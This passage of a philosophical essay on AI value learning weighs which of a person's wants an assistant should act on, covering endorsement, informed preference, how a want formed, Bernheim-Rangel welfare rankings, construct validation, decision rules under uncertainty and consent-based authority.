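David Enoch, whom Gwern quotes, raises a different doubt. If people's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why we should correct the desires first, since correcting them seems to assume that there is something for them to get right. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong.

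Under the informed-preference premise, the guest's wish counts only if she still wants the wine after learning where it came from. She may still want it because she enjoyed it, but she is unlikely to pay €18. The woman with the television would probably not want to keep her habit once she knew she no longer enjoyed it. Learning how the app chose his videos might put the man off politics, or he might say he was glad to have found the subject.

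The learner would need to measure what people believe, work out which false beliefs matter, and see what changes when it corrects them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that what an informed self could reasonably want you to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to you. A learner that can't explain its recommendation to the smoker should therefore hesitate to act on it.

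### How the want came about

The hypnotist and video app examples suggest a premise about history, namely that a value learner should act on a want only if it developed in a way the person would accept on looking back.

John Christman defended a theory of this kind in 1991. Roughly, a desire is your own if you paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it had you paid attention. You must also be able to reflect on the desire without deceiving yourself, and the desire's history must not have impaired that ability.

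Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences supplies the best argument for considering how a preference was formed. Elster used the fable of the fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, as a model of how people stop wanting what they can't have. A woman whose family would never have let her go to university may sincerely say she has no interest in studying, and her choices and brain responses might agree. But a learner that took this as a reason not to tell her about a scholarship would be treating the effect of the restriction as a justification for it. Elster did not object to every adaptation, and contrasted the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have.

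But a want with a bad history can still be among the best things in someone's life. A pianist may have learned to love the piano from a father who hit her when she played wrong notes. She resents how it happened and would have resisted if she could have. Under the history premise, the learner should ignore her love of the piano, which would harm her again.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the history partly shaped the person who looks back on it. Bob may be grateful to the recommender that converted him to conspiracy theories. Christman's condition about impaired reflection could exclude his case, but we would need to say what impaired his reflection without assuming that nobody who reflects well believes in conspiracy theories.

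The history premise is at least relevant to the man with the app. Under this premise, his interest counts if and only if he would accept how the app produced it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* addresses a related problem. When people's preferences change, we can't use them to decide what is better for those people until we know which preferences to use. The history premise doesn't fully solve this, because the man might answer differently now than he would have a year ago.

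The drinker would probably not accept how his craving developed. Holton and Berridge (2014) write that once addiction is under way, the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own", and few people would agree to that in advance. The guest would object that her host misled her. The woman with the television, however, formed her habit over years of evenings that she enjoyed, and she might accept every one of them. Her habit therefore probably counts under the history premise, although she no longer gets anything from it.

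To apply the premise, the learner would need records from before the want developed, evidence about what influenced it, and the person's opinion of that influence. If the learner may have influenced the want, it would also need a comparison group.

### Verdicts on the four cases

| Premise | Alcohol craving | Mislabelled wine | Unnoticed habit | Interest shifted by an app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any actual desire | Counts, but other desires may outweigh it | Counts | Counts | Counts |
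| Genuine attraction only | Counts if drinking appeals to him, but other desires may outweigh it | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Endorsement | Doesn't count | Counts | Undecided until she considers it | Counts if he endorses it |
| Informed preference | Probably doesn't count | Counts only if she still wants it once she knows the price | Probably doesn't count | Counts if it survives learning how the app works |
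| Acceptable history | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Probably counts | Counts only if he accepts what the app did |

The measures agree in all four cases, but only the premise that any actual desire counts leads to the same basic verdict in each. Combining premises would be stricter. If a want had to be both endorsed and informed, for example, the craving would not count, and the guest's want could count only after the guest had heard about the €3 bottle. But each added requirement gives the learner another reason to overrule people and another judgment it could get wrong.

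### When agreement is useful evidence

The premises also differ in how much a learner can gain when its measures agree. In the earlier calculation for one smoker, agreement raised the probability that he endorsed smoking from 0.50 to 0.68, and the probability of a craving or shared bias from 0.20 to 0.27.

If any actual desire counts, the smoker has one that counts under either explanation, because a craving and a wish that depends on a mistake are both desires. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the smoker has a want the learner should take into account from 0.70 to 0.95. It is strong evidence here because only noise has to be ruled out.

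Under the endorsement premise, only the 0.68 matters. The learner would gain far more from one honest answer about whether the smoker wants the desire to move him. Agreement becomes useful again if the learner compares that answer with another measure of endorsement.

For genuine attraction, agreement helps to the extent that the measures respond to appeal and not merely to urges or routines.

Under the informed-preference premise, agreement between measures taken from misinformed people is nearly irrelevant to whether they would still want the same things if they knew the facts. The learner could tell the guest that the bottle's price was false and measure her again. If her brain response, rating and wish to buy all stay high, the false price wasn't responsible for them. The same procedure would not help much with the drinker, who can know all the facts and still crave a drink.

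Under the history premise, agreement can even count against a want. Suppose half the users who seem keen on politics were keen before they joined the app, and the app created the interest of the other half. The measures agree for 60% of the long-standing enthusiasts but 90% of the new ones, because the app pushed the new enthusiasts' behaviour and answers towards the same level. The app therefore created the interest of 0.45 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 60%, of the users whose measures agree. A learner that took into account how people's interests developed would have more reason to investigate these users than the ones whose measures disagreed.

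## Premises from welfare economics about choices made without error

Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, so they don't have to ask whether people endorse their wants or how those wants arose. This approach, called revealed preference, is hard to apply when choices conflict. In one experiment, students who had just received a free coffee mug typically wanted about $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who could pick either a mug or some money, typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), receiving the mug first is a poor reason to more than double its price, but that doesn't tell us which price is wrong.

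### Ranking options without settling every conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to rely on choices without deciding which of two conflicting choices is right. They describe a choice situation as a pair, (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is the set of conditions that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't treat as part of any option, such as which option is the default or which comes first on a list. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is available.

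Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about Mary, whose default health plan, Bronze, is cheaper than Silver and Gold but covers less. She has no interest in switching. Suppose she would be just as content to stay in Gold if that had been the default, and she never picks Silver when either of the others is available. Bronze and Gold then both rank above Silver, but they are unranked relative to each other because she would choose each in some situation where the other is available.

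The ranking can leave some options unranked, but it never goes in a circle. Suppose a man picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a banana, and a banana over an apple. These paired choices give no best fruit. But he must also pick one when all three are available. If he picks the apple, he has chosen an apple when he could have had a banana, and a banana when he could have had an apple. The ranking therefore places neither above the other, which breaks the circle.

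In 2016 Bernheim showed that only one ranking meets three modest requirements. It must contain no cycles, it must put x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must never imply that a choice that counts was a mistake. Once the analyst has decided which choices count, adding ratings or brain scans can't change the ranking. For example, if a woman always refuses wine, a strong brain response to it won't move wine up her ranking. Ratings and scans are still useful for spotting mistakes and for predicting choices that people have had no chance to make, such as how much they would pay to prevent oil spills. But agreement between neural, behavioural and self-report measures doesn't itself affect the ranking.

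### Which choices to leave out

To rank Bronze against Gold, we have to discard some of Mary's choices. Suppose when Gold is the default, she thinks it is the only plan that covers her local hospital, although her enrolment letter says all three do. An analyst could exclude the choices she makes while she believes this. Another analyst might find a similar misunderstanding when Bronze is the default.

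| Choices that count | Bronze and Gold |
|---|---|
| All of them | Unranked |
| Only those with Bronze as the default | Bronze ranks above Gold |
| Only those with Gold as the default | Gold ranks above Bronze |

Mary behaves the same way in all three rows. The ranking changes because of a normative premise about which of her choices deserve respect, together with evidence about what she misunderstood.

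Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with information available to them, and they choose differently when they understand the options correctly. In Bernheim's example, Norma has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She later misremembers the pears as bananas and takes the yellow box. If she would take the red one after looking again, her first choice was a mistake. An analyst can establish this without knowing whether apples are better than pears.

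This premise is narrower than the informed-preference premise. Read literally, it doesn't exclude the choice of the dinner guest who wants to buy the €3 wine, because she drew a reasonable conclusion from the false information her host gave her. To exclude her choice, an analyst would have to add that choices based on other people's deceptions don't count.

It also doesn't exclude most choices made out of unwanted habit. The woman who turns on the television every evening isn't confused about her options, so her choices count. If she never leaves it off, her choices rank television above a quiet evening. Bernheim accepts conclusions of this kind. If an economist claimed that a man who never orders salad really prefers it but doesn't order it because of habit, Bernheim would not believe the claim unless the man ordered salad in some setting.

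Conflicts between choices made at different times are harder to resolve. A woman who sets a limit on her phone in the morning and overrides it at night has made two choices about the same evening. Some people would trust the morning choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because only then could she feel what the phone was worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking her which choice should count doesn't settle the matter. She would have to answer in advance, so her answer would be one more choice like the morning one. The analyst can't rank keeping to the limit against overriding it without a reason to exclude one of the two original choices.

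### Can a brain scan identify a mistake?

Bernheim and Rangel suggest using psychology and neuroscience to find choices that rest on misunderstandings. In their example, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye specialist found that he was blind, we would rely on his choice of x. A brain scan showing damage to his visual system would support the same conclusion.

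The scan is evidence that he couldn't read the description. The method also relies on the value judgement that a choice made without reading the description should count for less. The scan isn't evidence for that judgement, but hardly anyone would dispute it, and people with very different ideas of a good life can share it.

Their main application, addiction, needs a more controversial judgement. They argue that a system in the brain learns how well cues predict rewards, and that addictive drugs make it malfunction when cues associated with the drug are present. They conclude that choices made near those cues rest on badly processed information, and that we should go by choices made elsewhere, such as commitments in advance. On this argument, we could ignore what the man in treatment for alcohol dependence orders in a bar without first asking whether he endorses the craving.

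However, if Robinson and Berridge are right that people can want something without liking it, he could know exactly how little he will enjoy the drink and still want it. His craving would then not be a faulty forecast. He would understand his options, so the learner would need another reason to exclude his choice, such as his own rejection of the craving.

Calling a brain response a malfunction also assumes a standard for how strong it should be. If a father's brain responded far more strongly to his daughter's voice than the pleasure of one evening with her would justify, few people would disregard his decision to drive across the country to see her.

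Some researchers hope to find how good an option is for someone directly in the brain. *The Futile Search for True Utility* (Fumagalli, 2013) discusses the claim that particular brain areas literally compute utility. In traditional decision theory, utility is a mathematical representation of the preferences revealed by people's choices, so nothing in the brain has to correspond to it. Fumagalli gives empirical and conceptual reasons to doubt that economists should base their analyses on a neural measure of utility instead. Fumagalli's later *(F)utility Exposed* argues that such measures would be inadequate even if researchers solved the severe problems of making them accurate and reliable.

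Even a brain signal that accurately tracks a quantity doesn't show whether that quantity is welfare. In an example from Bernheim, two economists accept the same model of people's choices but disagree about which of its two quantities measures how good an option is for the person and which measures how much it attracts attention. A brain signal that tracked one of the quantities perfectly would be consistent with both views.

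### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object instead to preference purification, the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term for working out what someone would have chosen if their reasoning had not gone wrong. Much of behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent, relies on this method. In their view, it treats each of us as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and assumes that the agent's consistent preferences would remain if we corrected the shell's errors. But nobody has explained how this agent reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent.

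They imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a vast memory. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. So with all Joe's errors removed, his choice might still depend on the display.

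This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to arrange the counter according to Joe's true preference, but less of one for Bernheim and Rangel, whose ranking would leave cake and fruit unranked. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden accepts that this part of their framework doesn't involve an inner rational agent. But he thinks the exclusions do, because they appeal to what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

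Bernheim doesn't believe in true preferences either. In Bernheim's view, people weigh the many parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. Bernheim replies to Sugden that mistakes concern only facts and logic, such as what is in the yellow box. Thoma (2021) also defends the framework, provided that economists rethink its normative foundations.

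Sugden grants the point about the boxes but disagrees about a case involving compound interest. Suppose a man can buy either a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, or a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two pay the same, since 10 × 1.06^15 is about 24. He would give $12 for the first and $16 for the second, and he fails a test on compound interest. Bernheim and colleagues would exclude his valuation of the first investment and conclude that both are worth $16 to him. Sugden objects that a growth rate and a final sum are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. An ordinary investor may not value an investment by first working out what it will pay, so we can't assume that he got that step wrong.

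Sugden is right that a failed test doesn't show how the man arrived at $12. But the man will be paid in dollars, so he would probably welcome having the percentages converted to dollars. A learner could show him that both investments pay $24 and then ask him again.

### Respecting opportunity instead

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes two basic kinds of approach. Some infer what is good for people by requiring that it not vary with context, while others give priority to consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that people's own choices should decide.

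Sugden firmly favours choice, and proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. A woman of 30 has good reason to want a larger pension, even though she can't know whether she will spend it on a cruise, nursing care or finding homes for stray dogs. Sugden argues that, in the same way, having more options is in people's interests whether or not they will choose consistently among them.

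A learner that followed this criterion would try to widen Mary's options instead of working out which plan she really wanted. That would protect her from a confident but mistaken estimate. But somebody still has to set the default, and the criterion doesn't help with that, because all three plans are available to her whichever one is the default. The criterion also seems too lenient towards the video app that got a man interested in politics, since he could still have searched for gardening videos.

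Not everyone wants more options, as the people who set limits on their own phone use showed. Sugden concedes that he says relatively little in *The Community of Advantage* about people who recognise that they have a self-control problem. The claim that opportunity comes before welfare is itself a normative premise, and someone who cares mainly about how people's lives turn out could reject it.

### What a value learner could borrow

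A value learner could use the unambiguous ranking without treating choice as the only guide to what is good for people. When a person's relevant choices between two options conflict, it would report the options as unranked instead of averaging the choices. It could then ask the person or keep both options open.

The rule needs adjusting for real data, because a single slip can undo a ranking. If a man orders tea 999 times and presses the coffee button once by accident, the rule no longer ranks tea above coffee. Bernheim and Rangel consider following the usual choice and ignoring rare exceptions, but point out that the rare situation may be the one in which someone finally understands the options. It would be safer to discard the coffee order only if there is some evidence that it was a slip, such as the man pouring the coffee away.

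An analysis can leave some options unranked and still reach a useful conclusion. Bernheim describes a study of default contributions to American workplace pensions. The default strongly affects how much employees save, but economists disagree about why, and so about which choices to respect. The best default depended surprisingly little on whether the analysis treated the apparent effort of switching as real, because only people who switch make that effort, and for them it tends to be small.

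The learner could also keep an explicit list of its grounds for discounting choices, with the evidence and the normative premise that each one requires:

| Ground | Evidence needed | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| The person misunderstood available information | A factual question, or a different choice after a reminder | Choices count only if people understand what they have been told |
| Someone deceived the person | The true facts, and a new choice once the person knows them | Choices that result from deception don't count |
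| The person was tempted | A conflicting choice made in advance | Plans outrank impulses |
| The learner changed what the person wanted | Measurements from before it could do so, and a comparison group | Influence needs the person's acceptance |

Someone who rejects a premise could remove that row and see which rankings change. Bernheim applies a demanding standard even to the first ground. One study found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. The researchers treated purchases made under the ordinary tags as mistakes, but a survey of shoppers leaving the store showed that they knew about the tax. Bernheim concludes that the researchers assumed a misunderstanding without proving it.

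Sugden adds that such corrections can be justified to the people affected only if those people accept that they make the error. Most people will admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they may welcome a rule that makes the important clauses prominent, but car buyers may not agree that they neglect fuel costs. If Mary says that she knew about the hospital all along and stayed in Gold for its lower deductible, the learner should restore the choices it excluded, and Bronze and Gold will be unranked again.

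## Whether agreement can serve as a default guide to what people value

If Mary's health plan lapses at midnight and nobody can reach her, her AI assistant has to choose between renewing Bronze, renewing Gold and letting her go without cover. A value learner will often have to make such choices without being able to ask, which is the best practical argument for letting it act provisionally on whatever the brain, behaviour and self-report measures agree about.

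Relying on a single measure would usually be worse, because agreement between measures helps rule out errors that affect only one, such as accidental clicks or misread questions.

Cravings, mislabelled wine and stale popcorn are also unusual cases, which researchers study because people's motives diverge in them. In an ordinary week, a woman might buy bread, phone her sister and take her son swimming. If someone asked whether she was content to act on her wish to do these things, she would probably find the question odd.

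### Testing the assumption behind the default

Suppose a learner should serve the values people endorse. Agreement can then stand in for endorsement if, in the domain where the learner acts, people endorse most of the wants that all three measures agree on. Researchers could test whether this condition holds.

Researchers could take a random sample of 200 grocery items that all the measures indicate people want. On another day, when nobody is hungry or in a shop, the researchers would give each person the relevant facts and ask whether they want their wish for the item to guide what the learner buys. If people said yes to 184 of the 200, the endorsed share would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%.

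The researchers should ask the same question about items on which the measures disagree. If people endorsed 91% of those too, agreement would add almost nothing, and the learner would do well only because people endorse most of what they buy. The researchers should also look at the 16 failures. If 12 of them were bottles of wine for people trying to drink less, the default would be a bad guide to those people's wine purchases, even though it would be fine for bread.

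None of the experiments on craving, wine or habits measured endorsement alongside brain activity, behaviour and self-report, so we don't know how often agreement among the three matches what people endorse, even for groceries. There is no reason to expect the same figure for late-night videos.

### The precedent of well-being questionnaires

Well-being researchers have a similar problem, since nobody can check a questionnaire against a known amount of well-being. They accept a questionnaire largely because its scores agree with other measures in the ways they expect, a procedure called construct validation.

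One popular questionnaire, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, has five statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". When its developers tested it in 1985, a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated at 0.43 with interview ratings of how active they were and how interested they were in directing their own learning. A contented but inactive person would have lowered this correlation, so it is reassuring only if being active and interested in learning is part of a good life, or at least a sign of one.

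Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, defend this logic in principle. Scientists who built the first good thermometers had no independent access to temperature either, so they improved their instruments and theories together, using each to correct the other. Well-being researchers could do the same if they considered everything known about well-being, including philosophers' arguments about what it is. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes two rivals to this joint approach. One builds measures on philosophers' theories, and the other starts from direct measures of well-being and studies what affects them.

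Alexandrova and Haybron complain that, in practice, researchers look at the correlations and neglect the theories. Their example is PANAS, a 20-item mood questionnaire whose developers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or stress, which seem far more important to how someone's life is going.

Correlations also can't show which of two respectable measures is better. People's overall judgements of their lives are more closely related to income, while their feelings are more closely related to being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Both patterns are plausible, so both measures pass. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to assess "normative validity" too, which is whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. A value learner should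 do the same, so the precedent doesn't support relying on agreement alone.

### What the argument from agreement has to assume

When eyewitnesses independently give the same account, we have more reason to believe them. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, accept that agreement between well-being measures can increase our confidence in the same way, but they argue that this requires us to be willing to let the correlations change our theory of what well-being is.

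In their example, one theory holds that students' well-being consists in developing their talents, and another that it consists in having more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. If scores based on the second theory fit better with students' income, social life and satisfaction with life, then by the logic of construct validation that theory is better supported, other things being equal.

Many moral philosophers would reject that conclusion. They think we find out what makes a life good through argument and counterexamples, and that no survey could refute a theory about it. For them, agreement can help us measure well-being only once we know what it is. Lange and Grünbaum see a dilemma. If data can revise our theory of well-being, we risk neglecting that well-being is a matter of value, but if data can't, construct validation gives no answer to people who doubt that we can measure well-being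 at all.

The smokers show how awkward the first option would be for a value learner. Their answers about the pill were the best measure of endorsement and had the weakest correlations with everything else. Someone who let correlations decide which motives count would have to treat this as evidence against endorsement. That seems absurd because most of us had reasons for caring about endorsement before we saw any data. Those who want correlations to play a part can reply that they would weigh them against such reasons. That is sensible, but their argument would then no longer rest on agreement alone.

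### Claims that mix facts and values

The claim "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" depends on a judgement about what well-being is, even though it sounds like an ordinary finding. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which a value judgement helps to define at least one variable. A learner's conclusion that high brain, behaviour and self-report scores go with valuing wine is also a mixed claim.

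Alexandrova thinks such claims belong in science, but warns that researchers may fail to notice the value judgement they are making, or may impose it on people who have good reasons to reject it. Peters (2020) replies in *Values in science* that researchers can avoid both problems by stating the judgement as a condition, as in "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with less of it". Readers can then accept the finding even if they reject the condition.

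Alexandrova had considered this solution and objected that someone still has to choose which condition to study. Peters answers that researchers might choose one simply because nobody has studied it yet. That seems right for a scientist publishing a paper. A value learner could also report that a man values wine *if* the shared cause of all three measures is what he values. But if it then orders wine for him, it acts as though that condition were true.

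Alexandrova also recommends checking whether a conclusion holds under every plausible view of well-being. One study found that higher income improved people's evaluations of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes a country better off depends on the measure. A learner could similarly check whether a conclusion about what someone values holds under each of its ethical premises. The retired teacher's visits to her neighbour would probably count as something she values whether the learner used actual desire, attraction, endorsement, informed preference or history. Agreement among these premises is a better reason to act than agreement among the three measures, because the learner doesn't have to choose between the premises.

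### Reasons to suspend the default

If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, though it may be red anyway. Philosophers call such information a defeater. At least four kinds of defeater can undermine agreement between measures as evidence of what someone values, and a learner could look for signs of each.

- **Addiction.** The person has sought treatment or repeatedly tried to cut down, or the urge began soon after a new prescription.
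- **False belief.** The want depends on something the learner can check, such as what a bottle of wine cost, and the person is wrong about it.
- **Unnoticed habit.** The behaviour happens at the same time and place, continues when the outcome gets worse, and stops when the person is away from home.
- **Prior influence by the system.** The learner's own records show that it promoted something before the person wanted it.

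Finding a defeater doesn't show that the person rejects the want. The runner who trained herself to put her shoes on without thinking has a habit she endorses, and a man in treatment for alcohol dependence may have a good reason to buy wine for his guests. When the learner finds a defeater, it should stop relying on agreement and look for other evidence, usually by asking the person.

The four checks are also incomplete. The woman who says she has no interest in university, because her family would never have let her go, could pass all of them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that some people want to control how others live or to see them fail. They may endorse these wants wholeheartedly, so a learner also needs limits that don't depend on what its user endorses.

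### Comparing four rules

When the measures agree, the learner could always act, act unless it finds a reason not to, act only if the person can undo the result, or ask first. The best rule depends on how many of the wants it would act on are ones the person doesn't endorse, and on how much harm each mistake does.

Suppose serving an endorsed want is worth 10 points to a woman and doing nothing is worth 0. Serving an unendorsed want loses her 5 points if she can undo it, as with a jacket she can return, and 200 if she can't, as with an angry message to her boss. Looking for defeaters loses no points, catches 70% of unendorsed wants and wrongly blocks 10% of endorsed ones. Asking her loses her 2 points because it interrupts her. She always approves wants she endorses, but she also approves 10% of those she doesn't, perhaps because the urge is still strong.

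If u is the share of unendorsed wants among those on which the measures agree, and L is the cost of a mistake, the average results are:

act on agreement: 10(1 − u) − Lu

act unless there is a defeater: 9(1 − u) − 0.3Lu

ask first: 10(1 − u) − 0.1Lu − 2.

The rule about undoing gives the same result as the first rule for jackets and 0 for messages.

| Rule | Jacket, 5% unendorsed | Jacket, 40% unendorsed | Message, 5% unendorsed | Message, 40% unendorsed |
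|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on agreement | 9.3 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −74.0 |
| Act unless there is a defeater | 8.5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | −18.6 |
| Act only if she can undo it | 9.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 | −4.0 |

For jackets, the learner should act on agreement when unendorsed wants are rare and check for defeaters when they are common. For messages, it should ask first when 5% of the wants are unendorsed. At 40%, it should send none, because she wrongly approves so many messages that even asking does more harm than good.

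Acting on agreement beats doing nothing only if u is below 10 / (10 + L). This threshold is 67% for jackets but less than 5% for messages. In the earlier calculation for one smoker, agreement still left a 32% chance that he didn't endorse smoking. That risk would be tolerable for a decision like the one about jackets, but far too high for one like the one about messages.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, generalize this reasoning to decisions that affect several people. An AI system would choose between methods, such as following a rule, simulating a negotiation or consulting the people involved, by weighing each method's expected benefit against the time and resources it requires. The benefit is the product of everyone's gains, so a plan that leaves one person with no gain scores zero. A slow, resource-intensive method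 is worth using when the information it provides improves the decision enough to justify the time and resources. In the woman's case, asking her is better than acting on agreement between the measures once about 1% of her wants for messages are ones she doesn't endorse, but for jackets the figure must exceed 44%.

The rule about undoing can fail when small decisions add up. One unwanted video wastes a few minutes, but Mary can't get back a thousand evenings of them, and they may have changed what she wants. The learner should therefore judge a long series of small decisions as one large decision. Doing nothing can also cause harm, as it would if Mary's insurance lapsed.

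The whole table is based on the assumption that serving a want the person doesn't endorse is a mistake. If any actual desire counts, sending the angry message gives her something she wanted, and how bad that is for her depends only on which of her other desires it frustrates.

### Consent and agreed norms

A learner could also get its authority to act from the person's permission. Suppose a woman tells her assistant that it may reorder groceries without asking, must check with her before spending more than £50, and must never buy wine. Agreement between measures can still help the assistant predict which bread she would like, but its authority to buy that bread comes from her permission. If a craving later raises all three measures for wine, the assistant still must not buy it, because she has told it not to.

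For systems that affect many people, the permission would have to come from shared norms. Gabriel argues that someone who thinks they have found the correct moral theory should not simply build it into machines, because that would impose it on everyone who reasonably disagrees. Gabriel looks for principles that people could accept as fair despite their differences. These might be ones that people already share for different reasons, ones they would choose without knowing their place in society, or ones they adopt through democratic discussion and voting.

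In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to particular kinds of AI system. They treat preferences as evidence of people's values and want each system to follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. They suggest that a good assistant would not assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It would help people think through hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and it would refuse to harm others on a user's behalf.

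Well-being research offers a small example of such a procedure. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. The final set included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova would go further and have researchers, policymakers and members of the public discuss the options together, but admits that this would be expensive and might not work.

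Consent has some of the same weaknesses as the measures. The woman could ban wine in the morning and lift the ban at night, and Bob would consent to seeing more conspiracy theories once he had come to believe them.

Agreement between people can also be hard to find. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found widespread support for principles such as fairness and transparency, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems do not currently learn from a list of values that humanity as a whole would accept. It says that training a model on people's ratings partly rewards a confident tone and neat formatting.

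Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree to, and that shared norms matter less when a system hardly affects anyone but its user. The second point is persuasive, but the first brings back the original difficulty, because developers would have to decide which of people's present opinions to correct and then predict what those people would agree to.

People can also agree on something terrible. Most of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would have voted to send Jim back to slavery. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality for this reason. But any procedure that can overrule what people have agreed needs a standard other than that agreement.

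Still, relying on permission has a practical advantage over inferring values from agreement. A woman who finds an unwanted bottle of wine in her shopping can ask which instruction the assistant followed and change it. If the assistant had bought the wine because three measures agreed, she would have to dispute an estimate of her own values, and the assistant might treat her objection as only one more self-report.
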